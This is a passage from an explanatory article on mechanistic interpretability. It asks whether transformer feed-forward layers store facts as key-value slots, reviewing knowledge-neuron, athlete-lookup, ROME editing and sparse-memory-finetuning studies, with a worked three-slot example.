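They trained models with 86 to 162 million parameters and compared them with Llama-style models of the same dimensions.

| Change to the model | Effect on perplexity |
|---|---|
| Tied attention, one step | Slightly worse, with half the attention parameters |
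| Tied feed-forward layers, one step | Worse, with two-thirds of the feed-forward parameters |
| Tied attention, two steps | Can be better than the Llama-style model |
| Tied feed-forward layers, two steps | Still worse, but by less |
| Both parts tied, two steps | Comparable overall |

Widening the tied feed-forward layers to restore the missing parameters improved perplexity modestly but required more computation. Applying an ordinary feed-forward layer twice brought little or no gain, so the benefit of a second step seems to depend on the energy-based design. Three or more steps did not consistently improve the language models. Xu and colleagues suspect that training through so many steps is difficult, since further steps often helped on a small synthetic problem.

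In an additional test at 256 million parameters, models with both parts tied outperformed the Llama-style baseline despite having fewer parameters. They also had two extra layers, so tying alone can't explain the result.

These experiments show that, at least in small models, separate keys and values matter less for average prediction quality than one might expect. They don't show that ordinary training produces tied weights, and they didn't measure factual recall. Xu and colleagues also don't claim to have found a memory in the gated layer. They write that for its energy, "the link to memory association here is unclear", as are convergence and capacity. They also tried a convex form that would allow the kind of optimization behind Ramsauer and colleagues' update. It trained successfully but performed worse.

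### Keys and values in trained models

We can check whether ordinary training aligns keys and values by measuring the cosine of the angle between each slot's key and value in a trained model's weights. The cosine is 1 or −1 in a tied slot, and usually within a few hundredths of zero for random vectors of GPT-2's size.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) reports this cosine for every neuron in several trained models, as part of a search for universal neurons, which respond to the same inputs in models trained from different random seeds. In one GPT-2 medium model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons met the criterion for universality. These tended to have a higher cosine between input and output weights than other neurons in the same layer. A cosine can be high relative to the rest of the layer and still be well below 1, so this result doesn't establish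 that keys and values are nearly parallel, even in the roughly 1 percent of neurons that met the criterion.

Gurnee and colleagues also found that neurons active on a very large share of tokens have nearly opposite input and output weights. The value in such a slot is therefore close to a negative multiple of the key, so the slot nearly passes the symmetry test except for the sign. When the residual stream contains the key's direction, the slot subtracts some of it, whereas a Hopfield update would move the stream towards the stored pattern. This fits with hints from Elhage and colleagues that some neurons remove information from the stream.

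## What the slot picture says about stored facts

The equivalence holds even for random weights, so we would need five more premises to conclude from it that a language model keeps the Eiffel Tower's location in a slot.

| Premise | What the algebra implies |
|---|---|
| Facts sit in the feed-forward weights | Nothing |
| A slot's key recognizes the subject or the prompt | A slot responds to one direction of the query, which may or may not correspond to a subject |
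| A slot's value carries the answer | A slot always adds a multiple of the same vector, which may or may not favour an answer |
| One slot, or a few, serve one fact | Nothing |
| Changing the slot changes the fact | Changing a value alters the output for every query that activates the slot |

Some of the premises could be true and others false. For example, there is good evidence that feed-forward weights store facts, but much less evidence that each fact has its own slot.

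### Facts in the feed-forward weights

The clearest evidence comes from layers built to store facts. Dugan and colleagues took a one-layer transformer that modelled a synthetic language and replaced its feed-forward layer with one that stored an entirely different set of facts. The transformer then produced the new facts, and its loss on all other tokens rose by only about 3 percent. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) also constructs fact-storing layers and uses them to edit facts in modules. It analyses one-layer transformers and leaves pretrained language models to future work.

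The most detailed evidence from a pretrained model comes from Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who in 2023 studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. They reduced the lookup to five consecutive feed-forward layers, whose input was the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname. A linear readout then gave the sport. This reduced model was right 86 percent of the time on a filtered set of athletes. A person's sport is hard to guess from their name, so most of the association must be in the weights of those five layers.

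Attention was still necessary before and after the feed-forward lookup. Heads in the first two layers brought the first name to the surname's position, and later heads, including one in layer 16, extracted the sport from there.

Meng and colleagues had proposed a similar split after their noise experiments, in which feed-forward layers in the middle of the model recall the fact and attention near the top copies it to the output. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, repeated the noise experiments on grammatical agreement and could not tell the two stages apart. Many of the factual prompts didn't show two stages either. The athlete study therefore supports the premise for one kind of fact, but the boundary between recall and copying may lie elsewhere for others.

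### What the keys respond to

To find out what keys respond to, Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer language model trained on WikiText-103, which contains over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. They sampled 10 of the 4,096 keys in each layer and, for each key, retrieved the 25 text prefixes that gave it the largest slot weight. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25 prefixes.

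Annotators found at least one pattern for each of the 160 keys, with an average of 3.6 per key. The patterns covered 65 to 80 percent of the prefixes. In the lower nine layers, most patterns were shallow, such as prefixes ending in the word "substitutes". In the upper layers, more patterns were based on topic, such as television shows, or on meaning, such as one thing being part of another.

These results support the idea that keys detect patterns, but the patterns are much broader than a single fact. A key that responds to text about television shows could help with thousands of facts. The students also saw only the 25 prefixes that activated each slot most strongly, which are a tiny sample of what the slot does. Geva and colleagues found that a typical prefix activates 10 to 50 percent of a layer's slots, so an average slot is active on at least 10 million of the 100 million training prefixes.

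*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compares slots with features from sparse autoencoders. Researchers train these separate networks to break a layer's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In one test, a language model described the texts that activated a slot or feature, then used the description to predict whether that slot or feature would be active on new texts. A score of 1 means perfect prediction. The table gives results for a middle layer of each model.

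| | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.782 | 0.817 |
| Slots | 0.710 | 0.751 |
| Slots, keeping only the 10 most active | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| Slots in a model with random weights | 0.679 | 0.656 |

In Gemma, ordinary slots scored only 0.03 higher than slots with random weights. Keeping the 10 most active slots brought the score close to the autoencoder's, but those slots account for 16 percent of the variance in the layer's output in Gemma and 24 percent in Llama. The slots that are easiest to describe therefore leave out most of what the layer computes.

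One of the researchers also judged 50 random slots from the Gemma layer and 50 autoencoder features by hand, without knowing which method each came from. Eight of the slots responded to a concept, six responded to a surface pattern such as a particular word, and 36 showed no clear pattern. Of the autoencoder features, 35 were uninterpretable. The title's claim is fair, but mostly because the autoencoder's features are also hard to interpret.

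### What the values add

A value vector has the same width as the residual stream, so its dot product with each token's vocabulary vector gives that token a score. To compare keys with values, Geva and colleagues checked whether each value's highest-scoring token was the word that followed the training text that most strongly activated its key.

In layers 1 to 10, this almost never happened. From layer 11 the rate rose to as much as 3.5 percent, far above the 0.0004 percent expected by chance but still only about 140 of a layer's 4,096 slots. Of the 100 values that gave the highest probability to a single token, 46 had a top token that followed at least one of their key's 50 strongest prefixes. Some of these slots completed common expressions, such as "in large part" and "ship of the line".

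The test may miss slots that store an answer in a form that later layers have to translate. In the athlete study, the feed-forward layers wrote the sport at the surname, and an attention head then converted it into a prediction. A value that represents "plays baseball" for that head does not have to favour the word "baseball" directly. Geva and colleagues suggest that the lower layers may use a different representation from the output vocabulary.

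Even in the upper layers, a single slot rarely determines what the layer predicts. In at least 68 percent of cases, the layer's top token differed from the top token of every slot. When a slot did match the layer, the token was often a very common word such as "the" or "of". Geva and colleagues suggest that individual slots may cache the most frequent patterns, and that other predictions have to combine many slots.

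### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, tried to identify the slots behind a fact. They used BERT-base, which has the same number of feed-forward slots as GPT-2 small, and 27,738 facts covering 34 relations. For a fact such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin), they gave the model several prompts with the answer blanked out.

They scored each hidden neuron by raising its output a gradually from zero to its actual value A and adding up the effect on P, the probability of the right answer:

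A · ∫₀¹ P′(αA) dα

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" kept neurons whose attribution score was at least a fifth of the highest score on a prompt, then discarded those that didn't recur across enough of the prompts for the same fact. This left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact. Setting their activations to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling them raised it by 31 percent. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for high activation had almost no effect.

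Dai and colleagues adjusted the threshold for each relation until the average number of neurons lay between two and five, so the small number is not a discovery about BERT. The effect of suppressing these neurons is also less surprising given how they were selected. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the score above equals P(A) − P(0), the drop in probability when that neuron alone is set to zero, so the method selects neurons whose suppression lowers the answer's probability. The experiment adds the size of the effect, with about 71 percent of the original probability remaining after suppression.

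Dai and colleagues also collected new texts from the web. The knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on texts that mentioned both the subject and the answer, with the answer masked, and 0.019 on texts that mentioned only the subject, with random words masked. A slot that responds whenever the missing word should be a city could therefore produce much of this difference without storing anything about Dublin.

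The overlap between facts supports the same conclusion. Each fact had 4.13 knowledge neurons on average, and two facts with the same relation shared 1.23, nearly a third, so some of these slots probably serve the relation. Facts with different relations shared 0.09, which Dai and colleagues describe as almost none, but this is roughly 200 times the overlap of about 0.0005 expected if each fact's neurons were picked at random from 36,864. The method therefore repeatedly selects neurons from a small, influential group.

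Niu and colleagues applied the same method to grammar and got equally compact results. The method repeatedly identified one neuron in BERT for the singular words "this" and "that", and another for the plural words "these" and "those". Suppressing the plural neuron made other plural words such as "several" less likely. It also made "scattered" less likely, though that word only tends to occur with plural nouns and doesn't require them. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons track which words occur together.

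Suppression reversed no more than 5.2 percent of the model's choices in any of the grammatical tests they report in detail. They also cite an evaluation in which edits based on knowledge neurons changed a fact only 1.66 to 47.86 percent of the time, depending on the model and dataset. They conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge.

Finding grammar in the same layers doesn't show that they lack facts, since one layer can store both. The stronger objection is that the method finds a few neurons for anything the model can predict, so finding a few for a fact is weak evidence that the fact has its own slots.

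### Looking up an athlete's sport

The athlete study tested the idea of dedicated slots more directly. A single ReLU neuron can recognize one full name, as the earlier slot with key s + r did for the Eiffel Tower together with "located in". One slot per athlete would therefore work, but it would require a separate neuron for every athlete.

Sharing that slot with another basketball player causes a problem. When the query is the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector, every slot's scores satisfy

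score(Michael Jordan) + score(Tim Duncan) = score(Michael Duncan) + score(Tim Jordan)

If both real players score above the slot's threshold, at least one of the two invented players must too. A model that shares slots between athletes therefore has to use other slots to correct the false matches, or change the names' representation in an earlier layer.

The Google DeepMind team tested a version of the simple scheme in which individual neurons each recognize names and directly add what the model knows about those people. It failed in three ways:

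- The five layers should have worked independently. But cutting the connections between them, especially those from the first of the five, reduced performance significantly.
- The same neurons should have mattered for every fact about a person. For nine facts about Michael Jordan, the importance of a neuron for one fact had very little correlation with its importance for another. The exception was a pair of facts that both had years as answers.
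- The neurons that affected the answer directly should have combined the two names themselves. The researchers measured how much more a neuron responded to the full name than its separate responses to the two names would predict. In the median case, only about 23 percent of this excess arose at the neuron's own GELU. Earlier layers had already done the rest.

They also considered a two-stage scheme in which the early layers scramble each name into a nearly unique vector and the later layers look it up. If the model used this scheme in its pure form, the sport would be unreadable until the lookup began. Instead, a linear classifier recovered the sport increasingly accurately from layer to layer.

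One neuron, which was unusually easy to describe, responded more to baseball players than to other athletes. In random pairs with one athlete from each group, it responded more to the baseball player 89 percent of the time. Replacing its output with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The cosine between its key and its value was 0.456, far higher than for random vectors, so it partly strengthened a baseball signal that was already present. After the researchers removed the directions associated with that signal from its key, it still responded more to the baseball player in 83 percent of pairs.

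This is the closest thing to a fact slot in the study, but it covers a category of athletes rather than one person. It also responded to apparently unrelated text, such as the Wikipedia heading "External Links".

The researchers say they mostly failed to reverse-engineer the lookup. They studied about 1,500 athletes, while the five layers have over 50,000 neurons. Removing neurons one at a time can also miss a neuron's importance if others compensate for it. Their results rule out some simple arrangements but don't establish what the layers do instead.

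### Counting slots and weights

Models are also unlikely to store one fact per slot, because that would take many weights per fact. GPT-2 small has 36,864 slots, so it would use 56.6 million feed-forward weights to store 36,864 facts.

If a fact's answer is a single token, choosing it from 50,257 vocabulary entries takes at most log₂ 50,257 ≈ 15.6 bits. One such fact per slot would be about 0.01 bits per weight. Models in the biography experiments in *Physics of Language Models* stored 2 bits per parameter, about 200 times as much. At that rate, the feed-forward weights of GPT-2 small could hold about 113 million bits, enough for 7 million of these facts.

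The model stores fewer than 7 million facts of this kind, because its weights also have to encode grammar and everything else. But even one-fiftieth as many would be about four facts for every slot.

The two estimates also grow differently with width. Doubling the width of GPT-2 small, while keeping four hidden neurons per unit of width and the same number of blocks, doubles the slots to 73,728 but quadruples the feed-forward weights to 226 million. If capacity scales with the weights, a wider model can store more facts per slot because each key and value has more entries. Adding slots at a fixed width raises both numbers by the same factor, so it can't distinguish the two estimates.

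Counting knowledge neurons leads to the same conclusion without any assumption about bits. Dai and colleagues found an average of 4.13 neurons for each of 27,738 facts. That makes about 114,600 assignments of neurons to facts, or 3.1 per slot in BERT. The neurons were concentrated in the top layers, so the slots there must have served even more facts on average.

*MLPs are Hebbians* reports a construction with optimal storage capacity, so dense storage is possible by design as well as through training. It has a drawback, however. Dugan and colleagues found that how well a transformer could use a fact-storing layer depended on the layer's Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. When this constant is high, a slightly inaccurate query can retrieve the wrong answer.

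### Two facts in three slots

A small ReLU layer without biases shows how facts can share slots. The query is (2, 1) for "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and (1, 2) for "The Leaning Tower is located in". The last four columns give the dot product of each slot's value with the vocabulary vectors for four cities.

| Key | Weight, Eiffel | Weight, Leaning | Paris | Pisa | London | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
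| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Multiplying the values by their weights and adding them up gives the layer's output:

| Query | Paris | Pisa | London | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Leaning Tower | 4 | 5 | 0 | 3 |

The layer answers both questions correctly, and its output is exactly the weighted sum of its values. But all three slots are active for both facts, and no slot's value favours the right answer over every other city. Slot (1, 0) favours London, slot (0, 1) favours Rome, and slot (1, 1) favours Paris and Pisa equally.

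Deleting slot (1, 0) changes the Eiffel Tower's answer from Paris to Pisa, because the slot supplied Paris's small advantage. Someone who examined only the slot's value would take it for a London slot. Deleting slot (1, 1) makes both answers wrong, because its negative entries were cancelling the contributions to London and Rome, which now score highest.

In this layer, the fact about the Eiffel Tower corresponds to the slot weights (2, 1, 3) and the resulting weighted sum of the three values. The fact about the Leaning Tower uses the same values with the weights (1, 2, 3). Each fact depends on all three slots, so neither can be located in only part of the layer.

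### Changing a fact

Because the output is a sum over slots, adding a vector δ to the value of slot i changes the output for every query x by a_i(x)δ, where a_i(x) is the slot's weight. We can therefore change an answer through any slot that is active on the prompt. In the example, we can move the Eiffel Tower to Rome by raising the Rome entry of slot (1, 0) by 3, of slot (0, 1) by 6, or of slot (1, 1) by 2. Each edit raises Rome's total from 0 to 6, above the 5 for Paris. A successful edit is thus poor evidence that the edited slot held the original fact.

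All three edits also move the Leaning Tower to Rome. To avoid this, we can raise the Rome entry of slot (1, 0) by 4 and lower that of slot (0, 1) by 2. Rome's total is then 6 for the Eiffel Tower and stays at 3 for the Leaning Tower. This works because the edit targets the difference between the two towers' patterns of weights instead of a single slot.

Meng and colleagues' editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), adds one slot to the second matrix when described in the dual form of gradient descent. The slot's key is a pattern over the hidden neurons. ROME's success therefore supports the idea that feed-forward weights can hold facts, but not the idea that one neuron holds one fact.

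Niu and colleagues found that ROME changed the intended answer in 96 to 100 percent of cases in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. It did much worse when they tested other answers that should have changed as a result. After an edit changed its answer for the capital of Canada to Rome, GPT-2 XL still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain.

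We would expect the failure with Canada from a slot memory. Its keys match a question and its values supply an answer, so changing what "the capital of Canada" retrieves has no direct effect on what "Rome is the capital of" retrieves. The failure counts against calling the edited association knowledge, as Niu and colleagues argue, but not against a key-value memory. The toothache result is harder to explain this way. If the model represented the two phrases as having the same meaning at the layer ROME edited, they should have produced similar queries, and the edit should have carried over.

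In practice, too, a successful edit doesn't reliably show where a fact is stored. *Factual Association*, Bau Lab's summary of research on the subject, describes experiments that changed facts by editing weights in places other than those Meng and colleagues' noise method had identified.

### Teaching facts to selected slots

If each fact is spread over only some of the slots, a model might learn new facts with little damage to old ones by changing only the relevant slots. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* by replacing one feed-forward layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory layer of a million slots.

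They taught the model 1,000 facts from TriviaQA in sequence, using paraphrases of each fact. At every step, they updated the values of at most 500 slots, chosen by multiplying two quantities:

- the share of the current batch's slot uses that went to this slot
- log((B + 1)/(b + 1)), where b is the number of ordinary background batches that used the slot, out of B = 1,000

A slot used in every background batch gets a score of zero, because log 1 = 0. The second factor is about 4.6 for a slot used in only nine batches. The rule therefore avoids slots that the model uses for general purposes.

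Lin and colleagues measured forgetting by testing the model on NaturalQuestions. Its score fell by 89 percent after ordinary training, which updates all the weights, and by 71 percent after training with LoRA, a common method that trains small additional matrices. When only selected slots were trained, the score fell by 11 percent, and the model learned the new facts equally well.

Lin and colleagues chose the best-performing optimizer for each method, so the optimizers in the comparison differed. When they used the same optimizer for all three, updating only the selected slots still caused less forgetting. Choosing slots only by how often the current batch used them caused more forgetting than the full rule, which suggests that some frequently used slots serve general purposes.

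Lin and colleagues also counted how many slots a fact involved. They typically found 100 to 500 slots, out of a million in the layer, that the model used both in every paraphrase of the fact and in the question. In two examples, the model could answer correctly after training on the top 25 slots, and in a third after training on the top 100. The true minimum may be smaller, since 25 was the lowest number in their main series of tests.

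*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to existing open models and chooses which slots to update by comparing their use in the current batch with their normal use. It also reports that selective updates preserved other abilities better than ordinary finetuning did. Neither experiment shows that the method would work on the slots of an ordinary feed-forward layer. In Geva and colleagues' model, a typical prefix activated hundreds of slots per layer, so it would be much harder to find slots that are active for one fact but not for other text.

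### What the picture explains and what it hides

The slot picture explains how a feed-forward layer can contribute an answer that isn't in the prompt. Each active slot adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, so we can calculate exactly how much it adds in the direction of "Paris". The picture also explains why the same weights can respond to a fact in different sentences. A slot's activation depends on the query's content, not on a word's position, so paraphrases can activate many of the same slots, as they did in Lin and colleagues' memory layer. In this picture, a wider hidden layer can store more because each additional neuron adds a key and a value.

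But a list of slots and the tokens their values favour most leaves out the sharing and cancellation that determine the answer in the three-slot example. Sharing makes a slot's role depend on which other slots are active, and with cancellation, an answer can require a slot whose value doesn't favour it.

The picture also leaves out the rest of the model. Geva and colleagues compared the top token of the residual stream before and after each feed-forward layer. In the vast majority of cases it stayed the same, even though the layer's own output usually ranked a different token first. When the top token changed, it rarely became the layer's top token and more often became a third one, a compromise between the stream and the layer. About a third of the model's final predictions were already the top token within the bottom few layers.

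A slot's effect on the answer therefore depends on what earlier layers have put in the stream and on what later layers do with the result. In the athlete study, the feed-forward layers could look up Michael Jordan only after attention had brought "Michael" to the "Jordan" position, and another attention head then had to move the sport to the end of the prompt.
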